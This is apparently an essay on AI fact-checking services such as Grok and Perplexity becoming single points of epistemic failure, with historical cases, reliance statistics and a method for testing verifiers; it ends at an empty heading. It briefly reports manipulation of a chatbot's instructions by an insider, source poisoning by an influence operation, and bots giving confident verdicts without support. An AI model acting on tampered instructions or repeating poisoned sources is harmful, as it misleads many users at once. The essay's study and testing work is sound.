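# Preventing AI-Run Verification Services from Becoming Single Points of Epistemic Failure

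## How AI verification works and when it becomes a single point of failure

AI verification is the use of an AI system to judge whether a claim is true. In its most familiar form, a reader on a social network tags a chatbot beneath a post, asks "is this true?" and gets a public answer about a minute later. A verification service relies mainly on an AI model to judge the truth or quality of a claim or a piece of work, such as a report. Its judgement is called the verdict, and might be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Every service has an operator, the company or body that runs it and can change its model, instructions and sources.

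Professional fact-checkers verified claims before chatbots existed and still do, but they work slowly and cover only a small share of the claims in circulation. An AI service can check almost any claim at any hour, and one service can answer millions of people. That scale makes it both attractive and worrying. In engineering, a single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops a whole system. A single point of epistemic failure is a source that so many people and other sources depend on that everyone adopts its errors and nobody is in a position to notice them.

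### One check from start to finish

Suppose a post claims that a town's tap water failed a lead test last week and that the mayor hid the result. A reader who doubts this tags Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X (formerly Twitter).

The service has to decide what it is checking. The post makes two claims, one about the water and one about the mayor, and readers will take a verdict of "true" as a finding against the mayor even if the service checked only the claim about the water. A bot that answers requests also examines only what its users doubt, so a falsehood that nobody doubts never reaches it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The share was 8% for 39 professional fact-checking organisations, which choose their own claims.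 The bot therefore checks claims that professionals leave alone. It also replied to only about 62% of the posts that called on it, according to *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026).

Next the service looks for evidence by turning the claim into search queries and collecting the results. The system that Li and Bakker tested on X in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* searched both the web and X before writing anything. For the town's water, a search might find a failed test from 2019, a dozen posts that copy the original one, and nothing from the water company, which has yet to issue a statement. Even a model that reasons well has to work from these results. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a trial of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated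 over 18 years. The models did better when researchers supplied curated evidence, which suggests that retrieval is a weak stage. New claims are harder still. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting claims to several chatbots just before publishing its own findings on those claims. Some models misidentified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel, and at least one accepted a fake council poster as official.

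The model then has to decide which pages to believe, whether they concern this claim or a similar one, and whether they settle it. In the example, the likely mistake is to take the 2019 test for last week's. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark of leading chatbots, records similar errors, in which chatbots gave outdated information as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. When the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the model should abstain, giving no verdict. Grok seldom did so in Wack and Warren's data, where it declined or deflected on 2.1% of the posts it answered and gave a mixed answer on another 20%.

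Last, the service publishes its answer. Wack and Warren report that Grok's median delay was 59 seconds and that only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Readers of an answer with no support cannot tell whether the check behind it was sound. A correct verdict can also become outdated if the water company releases its results the next morning and the old answer stays up under the post. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that people believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly labelled them false.

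The stages run in series, so their errors add up. If each of the four stages worked correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole check would work correctly about 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power).

### Drift, manipulation and correlated error

A verification service misleads all its users at once when something shifts its verdicts systematically, whereas a single wrong answer about one town's water misleads only the few people who read it. Such a shift can happen in three main ways.

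*Drift* is a change over time in the verdicts a service gives on the same evidence, whether or not anyone intended it. An operator may swap in a new model, reword the instructions or connect a different search engine, and a claim the service used to mark "refuted" may then be marked "supported". Outsiders can rarely see what the operator changed, only the verdicts that result. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the AI search service Perplexity debunked every false claim in an August 2024 test but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later. The false claims in circulation also change over a year, so drift as defined here may not explain the whole decline.

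*Manipulation* is deliberate action, by outsiders or insiders, to change what the service concludes. Outsiders usually manipulate its sources. A Russian influence operation that researchers call Storm-1516 spread a story that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and Perplexity presented it as fact, citing social media posts. Insiders can change the service's instructions directly. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok began posting unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to an AFP story in The Sun Malaysia.

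The remaining danger is that a second system, consulted to check the first, may make the same mistakes. *Correlated error* is the tendency of two verifiers to be wrong about the same claims more often than they would be by chance. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports a case in which Grok and ChatGPT both wrongly placed the same photographs in Afghanistan. Anyone who had used ChatGPT to check Grok's answer would have become more confident in the mistake.

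### How far reliance has gone

The fullest evidence on public use comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the Grok and Perplexity bots on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

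When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, and in the remaining third or so they differed less sharply. If each claim they contradicted each other on was either true or false, one bot was wrong every time, so at least 6.8% of all their verdicts on the posts they both rated were wrong.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since trained professionals would otherwise be only 64% accurate. The gap between bots and humans is more meaningful, but its size is uncertain. Wack and Warren report a smaller gap in a September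 2026 revision of the study, which counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its API, which lets programmers query a model directly. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. A buyer who tests the API version may therefore learn little about what the public receives.

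The study ended with a preregistered survey experiment on 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs meaningfully more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. When participants knew which model had produced the check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Since people change their minds in response to these fact-checks, a systematic error in them would presumably spread to people's beliefs too.

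The bots may have converged since then. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model re-examine a sample of the verdicts that Grok gave on requests from January and February 2026. Among the claims it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The 2025 study used a different method, so the figures do not form a trend. Higher agreement also would not by itself show that the verdicts had improved, because two systems will also agree more if they come to share the same mistakes.

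Other measurements suggest that many people use Grok, but most use it rarely. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025 and classed 21.7% of the interactions they sampled as fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) put verification at 17.8% of prompts in the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8% of users had called on the bot just once. Mei and colleagues also found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. A wrong verdict is thus more likely to spread through thousands of people separately asking about the same rumour and getting the same wrong answer than through one reply going viral.

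The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of survey respondents across 45 markets use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of these users (33%), or about one respondent in thirty, ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Chatbot users are more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% against 17%). In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking through to the original source, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through, so more than half of the users do not regularly do so.

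On these numbers, no AI service is yet a single point of epistemic failure for news in general, because almost everyone who uses one has other sources. But a service can become one for particular posts much sooner. Of the posts that users queried in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no Community Note (a correction that volunteers write and rate), so the bot's answer was often the only check on the post. The alternatives may also be shrinking. A working paper by Zhou and Hou, which Indicator describes, found that volunteers' activity in the notes programme declined in the three months after Grok's launch.

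### A hundred communities

A small calculation shows what changes when everyone uses the same verifier. Suppose a hundred communities each have their own verification service, and each service is wrong on 5% of claims. The errors are independent, so one service's mistake on a claim doesn't make another service more or less likely to make it. Now suppose a single service that is also wrong on 5% of claims replaces all hundred.

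Sharing one service doesn't change the average number of communities misled per claim. With separate services, about five of the hundred are wrong on any given claim. With the shared service, all hundred are wrong on one claim in twenty and none are wrong on the other nineteen, which also averages five.

The distribution of errors is different, however. The chance that all hundred separate services are wrong about the same claim is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹³⁰, and the chance that more than ten are wrong together is about 1%. With the shared service, the chance that everyone is wrong is 5%, or about fifty times in a thousand claims.

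| | 100 separate services, each wrong on 5% | One shared service, wrong on 5% | One shared service, wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities wrong on a claim, on average | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | about 10⁻¹³⁰ | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that some communities disagree | 99.4% | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most for detecting errors. When communities use separate services, a few communities nearly always disagree with the rest, and anyone who compares their conclusions will find the discrepancy and can ask which side is right. A shared service produces no discrepancies, so its wrong verdicts look exactly like its right ones. Disagreement helps only if the communities talk to each other.

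Real services are not fully independent. They read many of the same web pages, and some run on the same underlying model, so the result for a hundred of them would fall somewhere between the first two columns. How close they come to the shared case has to be measured and can't be inferred from the number of services.

### The case for one good verifier

The right-hand column of the table shows the best argument for concentration, and it is a serious one. A single service that errs on 2% of claims misleads two communities per claim on average, while the hundred separate services mislead five. Over a thousand claims, the single service prevents 3,000 wrong beliefs. If quality costs money, and one well-funded service can afford better search, better models and more staff than a hundred poor ones, then insisting on variety means accepting more error. The alternative to a good chatbot is also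 often a person with a search engine rather than a panel of independent experts. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

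The argument assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of people misled. That is reasonable for many claims, such as the age of a cathedral, where twice as many people being wrong is about twice as bad. But some harms depend on many people being wrong at once. A false rumour about a bank does little damage if 5% of depositors believe it, but may cause the bank to fail if all of them do. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of communities wrong at the same time. The separate services then average about 30 units of harm per claim (the square of the mean, 25, plus a variance of 4.75), while the shared service, with its 2% error rate, averages 200 (2% of 100 squared). The shared service would need an error rate of about 0.3% to do as well as the hundred less accurate ones. The square is an arbitrary choice, and nobody knows the true curve for most subjects, but the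 example shows that a lower average error rate is not enough to make the shared service safer when the harm comes from many people being wrong at once.

The argument also leaves open who notices the 2%. Whoever established that figure needed the right answers from outside the service. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper on AI and misinformation, describes this difficulty as a vicious circle. According to the paper, we can't know that an item is misinformation unless we know that the process that flagged it is reliable, and we can't know that the process is reliable unless we know that the items it flags really are misinformation. The paper concludes that AI should be one intermediary among many human ones, who contest each other's claims in public.

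Testers can score a central service on claims that are settled without it, such as when the laboratory publishes the water results or a court rules on what the mayor knew. The circularity argument therefore doesn't prove that nobody can validate such a service. The paper's more practical point still holds, since testers can examine only a very small sample of a system's decisions, and good results on that sample may not carry over to the others. For decisions outside the sample, people depend on someone objecting.

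In September 2026, Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence. These objections would have alerted anyone who asked all four chatbots that something was wrong, but someone who only asked Grok again would have received the same wrong answer.

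### When deference to one source is reasonable

Taking a verifier's word can still be rational. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people must take other people's word for most of what they know, and that they are rational to do so. In his account, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim. B has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that A carried out the inquiry needed to find out. Hardwig thinks that is enough, and that a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He also concedes that B can do little to check A. B might catch an obvious quack, but asking other experts about A only lengthens the chain of reliance, which has to end with someone who has the evidence. If B cannot find out who the experts are, B cannot rationally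 defer to them.

On this account, users can reasonably defer to an AI service when they have evidence that it carried out a proper inquiry. A link to the laboratory report is some evidence of this, but a confident tone is not. Grok provided no such evidence in the 9.8% of its answers that came with no support, or in most of the 59.8% that mentioned unnamed reports. There is a further problem when a verifier bases its verdict on another verifier's output, because the chain may not lead back to anyone who examined the water.

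Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig's account made the layperson's trust in experts too blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, and compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, one can ask whether a verification service could open the document at issue, and whether it can analyze a video or only read the caption. Goldman then considers five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

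Goldman holds that another expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not hold in general, so opinions that are not independent may still count for something. Even if Coady is right, agreement between two AI services that share a model and a search index gives a user weaker grounds for belief than agreement between two that share neither.

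When one verifier dominates, two of Goldman's five kinds of evidence almost disappear, because no rival is left to argue back and no other expert is left to agree or dissent. People can still see some of the verifier's interests, such as when its operator also owns the platform whose posts it judges. Track records and qualified appraisals are available only if someone outside the service keeps producing them. Switching to the most accurate verifier is therefore reasonable while enough other people keep checking by different means, but it becomes harder to justify as they switch too.

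## How earlier reference works and rating bodies failed

People relied on central sources long before AI could check a claim, and some of those sources stayed wrong for years while almost everyone trusted them. Historians, investigators and journalists have documented six cases in enough detail to show how the error got in, who noticed it and what happened next.

### Copied errors in logarithm tables

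Before electronic calculators existed, surveyors, astronomers and navigators multiplied long numbers by adding their logarithms, which they looked up in printed tables. Few users could recalculate an entry. People usually checked an entry by comparing tables by different authors and trusted it if the tables agreed, since two authors seemed unlikely to make the same mistake.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, found that this test could fail badly. In March 1827 he read a three-page paper to the Astronomical Society of London, *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*. The national survey of Ireland had needed accurate tables, and a comparison of existing ones had found six errors that several shared. *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 article in the *Edinburgh Review* that historians usually attribute to Dionysius Lardner,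 reports that the six errors appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six more from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set that acknowledged no earlier work. The earliest was Vlacq's, printed at Gouda in 1628, so compilers had been reproducing the errors for almost two centuries.

One of the six errors probably began as an accident in the printing shop. An 8 and a 4 in neighbouring entries had changed places, and the article suggests that the loose type stuck to the inking-balls and the pressmen put it back in the wrong order. Later compilers who shortened the logarithms to seven places dropped the misplaced digits, but the 8 had made them round up when they shouldn't have. At least sixteen sets of tables contain the resulting mistake.

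Shared errors can reveal copying, but shared correct entries can't, because everyone who calculates properly gets the same results. If an independent compiler had a 1% chance of making each of the six errors, the chance of making all six would be one in a trillion. Finding the errors by comparison also required at least one table without them. Vega's tables and the later printings of Callet's did not contain them. If those compilers had also copied Vlacq, only recalculation would have exposed the mistakes.

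People can also make the same error without copying from one another. The *Edinburgh Review* article reports that three or more people working separately for Prony, who managed the great French tables of the revolutionary period, sometimes returned the same wrong number. Two people who separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei made the same mistake. Francis Baily suspected an error, but when he recalculated the position, he at first got the same wrong answer. People who follow the same method can go wrong at the same step, so the article recommends that independent calculators also use different methods.

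Babbage published his own table of logarithms in 1827. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Table of the logarithms of the natural numbers from 1 to 108000* (2016), he compiled it by comparing many existing tables and recalculating entries where they differed. His readers found 32 errors in the last proofs before the printers cast the plates, and eight more afterwards. Even so, Roegel, who has reconstructed the table, notes many last-digit errors beyond 100,000. Babbage took that section from Callet, although he had exposed such copying himself.

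### Invented people in *Appletons' Cyclopædia*

*Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*, published in six volumes between 1887 and 1889, was North America's first comprehensive biographical dictionary, according to Jackson Williams's *Appletons' Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax* (2021). Scholars and students used it as a standard source, but some of its entries described people who had never existed.

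The botanist John Hendley Barnhart reported the fictitious entries in September 1919 in *Some Fictitious Botanists*, an article in the *Journal of the New York Botanical Garden*. He had spent years collecting information about botanists when he came across entries for people he had never heard of and could not find elsewhere. One of them, Alexander Daniel Koehler, had supposedly come to America under the inspiration of the explorer Humboldt and lived for seven years at Santa Fe. The Museum of Hoaxes' *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography* counts fourteen such botanists, while a December 1919 newspaper quoted in The Daily Gardener's *John Hendley Barnhart* gives eleven. Other researchers then began checking, and the Museum of Hoaxes now counts more than 200 suspicious entries.

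The usual explanation is that one or more contributors, who were paid by length, made up biographies that nobody checked. Such entries are hard to spot because most of their details can be true. Jackson Williams shows how easily this works by confessing to his own hoax, a blog post about an invented seventeenth-century scholar whose acquaintances were all real people.

Comparing the work with another general encyclopaedia would probably not have helped. A missing entry in a rival work would suggest only that the person was minor, and a rival that had copied the entry would have seemed to confirm it. Barnhart succeeded because he knew his small field well enough to find an absence suspicious. The discovery took thirty years, and even then readers of the six volumes had no warning unless they knew of his article.

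### The Beria pages

*Knowledge is Power* (Vladimirsky, 2019) describes the extensive checks on entries in the second edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopaedia*, which the state printed in 300,000 copies. A subject editor approved each entry and sent it out for a second opinion, other departments reviewed it, and specialist staff verified its dates and bibliography. An editor had to sign off every round. This procedure could catch wrong dates but not falsehoods that the government wanted in print, because the staff checked entries against officially approved sources and everyone involved answered to the same state.

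The fifth volume contained an admiring article on Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, as a "great son of the Georgian people". After Stalin died in March 1953, the new leaders arrested Beria and had him executed that December. The publishers then sent subscribers a letter that, according to Time, recommended cutting out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait with scissors or a razor blade and inserting the enclosed pages. The new pages were about the Bering Sea and the Bering Strait.

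Sources disagree about the date and the volume. Brumberg, who edited the journal *Problems of Communism*, dates the letter to early 1954 and places the article in volume II. Vladimirsky says the replacement came after the Communist Party congress of February 1956, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin. The letter, as quoted in *Time*, refers to volume V. The earlier date is more plausible, since the publishers had little reason to leave praise of an executed "enemy" in place for two years.

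The replacement removed a flattering article without putting an accurate one in its place. In June 1937, during Stalin's purges, the editor-in-chief of the first edition had already proposed a special binding that would make ideologically incorrect pages easy to swap. Apparently nobody adopted it, since readers still needed razor blades to remove the old pages.

But the publishers could only ask subscribers to replace the pages. Those who ignored the letter still had the old ones, and anyone who compared them with an altered copy could see what had changed. Restoring accuracy was harder. The publishers issued revised entries in a supplementary volume in 1957, but the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) reports that party officials were still pressing the compilers to praise Lenin in 1989, and that by 1991 the compilers no longer knew what was true.

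### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Volunteers write and govern Wikipedia. Each language edition chooses its own administrators, who can block other users, and "bureaucrats", who can appoint administrators. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to promote far-right versions of history.

Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out how this happened (*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, 2023). On the Serbian edition, one founder made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. On the Croatian edition, the founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and their successors promoted friends. For a time, one man was practically the only active bureaucrat. The group agreed on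 its positions in private chats and blocked editors who objected. It also appointed the "checkusers", who can see technical data showing whether one person runs several accounts. According to one interviewee, a checkuser later fabricated such data to clear himself.

The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedia articles on Jasenovac, a camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, called it a concentration and extermination camp. Versions of the Croatian article from 2017 to 2020 called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the estimates of known deniers the same weight as those of historians.

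*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) traces editors' complaints back to about 2007 and news stories to 2010. But the people with the power to correct the articles were the ones distorting them. The wider Wikipedia community eventually intervened from outside the Croatian edition and banned the group's leader in November 2020. In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an independent expert's assessment. It described the group as apparently made up of friends, sympathisers and political allies, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The expert recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with its sister editions, and that the communities consider merging the editions. The Foundation conceded that it had not understood some of the risks of running separate editions for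 what is largely one language.

Kharazian and colleagues think the Serbian edition largely escaped this fate because its early leaders let so many people in, but later events make that harder to judge. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Foundation banned at least six prominent Serbian editors on 30 March 2026. Magazines in Belgrade had accused the edition of nationalist bias, but an experienced editor told the newspaper that the six did not seem to be connected or to share a political line. The Foundation gave no public reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a second capture or made a mistake.

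### Credit ratings before 2008

Banks created mortgage-backed securities by pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first, so the top one could stay safe even if some borrowers defaulted. Most investors did not examine the loans and relied on ratings from agencies such as Moody's and S&P, whose highest grade, triple-A, meant almost no risk of loss.

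The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the ones it rated triple-A in 2006. Angelides (2010), the Commission's chairman, compared Moody's to a product tester who passes toasters as safe and then finds that 90% of them have caught fire.

The agencies made their worst errors when rating repackaged securities. Lower tranches were hard to sell, so bankers combined them from many pools into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which they also divided into tranches. Most of the original tranches were rated BBB or A, but the agencies rated about 80% of the CDO tranches triple-A, according to the Commission. They reasoned that the pools would not all go bad together.

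A simplified example shows how much depends on that assumption. Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose house prices collapse in one period out of ten, and 30% of borrowers default in that period and 2.2% in the others. The average default rate is still about 5%, so someone who checked only that rate would see no difference between the two pools, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten.

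House prices did fall across the country. The Commission wrote of the financial regulators: "They thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated."

A second agency's rating was little protection against errors in the first. A 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P both used outdated models, with too little data on risky loans and wrong assumptions about correlation. Each had rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. The agencies were also under pressure to give high ratings. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a rival. Legal rules required some pension funds, insurers and banks to hold highly rated assets, which made a high rating valuable whether or not it was accurate.

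Researchers dispute how bad the ratings were. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked payments on mortgage securities that banks had issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the triple-A ones had lost 2.3% on average. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the securities they studied had been modestly misrated, though 2.3% is a large loss for a grade that meant almost no risk. Their findings are compatible with the Commission's, since a downgrade is a change of opinion and may not lead to a loss. They also concern securities built directly from mortgages, whereas the assumption about correlation mattered most for the CDOs built from those securities.

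Investors had already bought the securities by the time mass defaults exposed the error. Both agencies had ignored internal warnings about the mortgage market, and the Senate report notes that a statute barred the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from examining the substance of their models. The 2010 Dodd-Frank reform law did little to change who pays for ratings, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by accuracy.

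### Surgisphere

In spring 2020, doctors urgently needed evidence about Covid-19 treatments. Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago, claimed to hold patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. Its founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote papers based on these records for two leading medical journals. On 1 May the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper on heart disease and heart drugs in 8,910 Covid-19 patients. On 22 May *The Lancet* published another, covering 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, which linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to higher death rates. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international Solidarity trial.

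Neither the journals' reviewers nor Desai's co-authors had examined the underlying records, so the papers depended entirely on one company's word. They appeared to have passed several separate checks because each journal had its own editors and reviewers, and the co-authors worked at respected institutions.

Outside researchers questioned the *Lancet* paper almost at once, and on 28 May more than a hundred of them signed an open letter listing its problems. One was that the paper attributed more Covid-19 deaths to a handful of Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere said it had mistakenly counted an Asian hospital as Australian. When independent auditors asked for the full data, the company refused, citing confidentiality agreements with its clients. The WHO resumed its trial on 3 June, and both journals retracted the papers the next day, 13 days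 after the *Lancet* paper appeared and 34 days after the other. *The Lancet* later required more than one author to directly access and verify the data.

On 5 June the British RECOVERY trial, which had randomly assigned patients to hydroxychloroquine, reported that the drug did not reduce deaths. Doctors who had stopped prescribing it because of the *Lancet* paper had made the right decision on worthless evidence. The paper did harm by interrupting the kind of trial that could show whether the drug worked.

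### The mechanisms and what exposed them

| Case | Mechanism | Time before exposure or correction | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm tables | Copying | Almost 200 years | Comparison with tables that lacked the errors |
| *Appletons' Cyclopædia* | Invention | About 30 years | A specialist's search of other records |
| *Great Soviet Encyclopaedia* | Control by the owner | A few years | The publishers' letter and unaltered copies |
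| Croatian Wikipedia | Capture by insiders | About 13 years from the first complaints to the ban | Comparison with other language editions |
| Credit ratings | Payment by the party judged, and similar models at rival agencies | Several years | Mass defaults |
| Surgisphere | An unseen common source | 13 and 34 days | Official death counts and a demand for the raw data |

Every detection method in the table relied on information that the source did not control. Detection speed depended largely on how many people had that information and a reason to use it. Australia published its death counts daily, and thousands of researchers were reading about hydroxychloroquine, but hardly anyone apart from Barnhart had reason to look for Koehler.

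More internal checking would have helped in some cases. An editor at Appletons who had tried to find one of Koehler's books might have ended the hoax in 1887. More checking would have done little for the Soviet encyclopaedia, where the checkers took their facts from the authority they would have had to contradict. The Croatian case shows a different problem, which is that an error can be public knowledge for a decade if nobody who objects can remove it.

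### Where the comparison with AI services breaks down

These mechanisms apply almost unchanged to AI verification services. Two services that rely on the same faulty page can both repeat its errors, as Vlacq's successors repeated his. Language models also invent sources. In March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using them to write articles, with exceptions for copyediting and translation. Bluerasberry and colleagues list made-up references among the problems that editors hoped to prevent. An invented reference that gets into Wikipedia can become evidence for the next AI service that reads the page. When a company pays a verification service to assess the company's own reports, the service has much the same conflict of interest as Moody's.

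The largest difference is that a printed edition doesn't change. Babbage could compare a table from 1628 with one from 1822, but once an operator replaces an AI model, nobody outside the company can question the old one. The service may also answer two users differently because they worded the question differently or because it took account of their earlier conversations. If their answers conflict, the users can't easily tell whether the service changed between their questions. The change to Grok's instructions was conspicuous, but a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

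Wikipedia's articles change constantly, but it keeps the old versions, so researchers could establish what the Jasenovac article said in 2017. AI services seldom publish a comparable history of their verdicts. Website security provides a precedent, since it gained public logs of certificates in the years after the 2011 break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar.

Some of the differences favour AI. Baily had to recalculate star positions by hand, while a tester can put thousands of claims to an AI service in a day and repeat the test a week later. Corrections can also reach more users. In 1607 Pitiscus published a corrected version of 86 faulty pages in the *Opus Palatinum*, a trigonometric table of 1596, but few copies received the new pages, and a later compiler reproduced the errors from an uncorrected copy in Berlin. The operator of an AI service can correct every future answer at once,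 though not answers people have already read and repeated.

An operator can introduce an error just as quickly, and no subscriber will still have the old pages. The new answers can be compared with earlier ones only if someone outside the company has saved dated answers to the same questions.

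## Testing the verifier against known answers

To find out how often a verification service is wrong, a tester must submit claims whose correct verdicts are already known. These claims are called known-answer items, and testing a verifier with them is called meta-evaluation. Anyone who can use the service can run the test, because it requires no access to the model or help from the operator.

### Running a test

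Suppose a county library service is deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to readers who ask about rumours. The librarians first define the population of claims that readers would actually bring. This choice can largely determine the result. A test built from the archives of professional fact-checkers, for instance, would contain a much larger share of false claims than the requests people send to Grok. The population also has to include pictures. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content generated by AI makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

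Next the librarians draw a stratified sample by dividing the claims into groups, such as health, local politics and images, and sampling each separately. If 2% of readers' questions concern medicines, a plain random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them, too few for a reliable error rate on medicines. The librarians might draw 60 medicine questions instead and give each one less weight when they calculate the overall error rate.

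A claim's source must not give away its verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) used a benchmark of 2,035 scientific claims from two existing datasets. All 152 contradicted claims came from one dataset, and all 1,025 claims with too little evidence came from the other. A model could score well on this benchmark partly by picking up differences in style between the datasets.

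Establishing the correct verdicts takes the most work. Two librarians research each claim separately, using laboratory results, council minutes or court rulings, and neither sees any AI verdict until both have finished. A third settles their disagreements. Some claims should have "not enough evidence" as the correct verdict, because otherwise the test would not penalize a service that never abstains.

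The librarians then submit the items unannounced over several weeks, using ordinary accounts and mixing the items with real questions. They word each item as a reader would and submit it more than once because answers vary.

Testers score the errors by severity. Telling a reader that water is safe when it failed a lead test is worse than misdating a cathedral, and a needless refusal to answer is usually less serious than either. A right verdict can also come with a false statement, which yes-or-no scoring would miss. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

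Finally, the librarians publish the items, the evidence for each verdict, the service's exact answers, and the dates. Publication uses up the items, so the next round needs new ones. Fixing the rules in advance also helps, because otherwise a tester can keep testing until the score looks good. In *GauntletScore*, a report on their own company's fact-checking engine, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe freezing the engine and committing to a stopping plan before running the first test claim. They ran every claim once and released the individual predictions.

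### Why the items must be new and look ordinary

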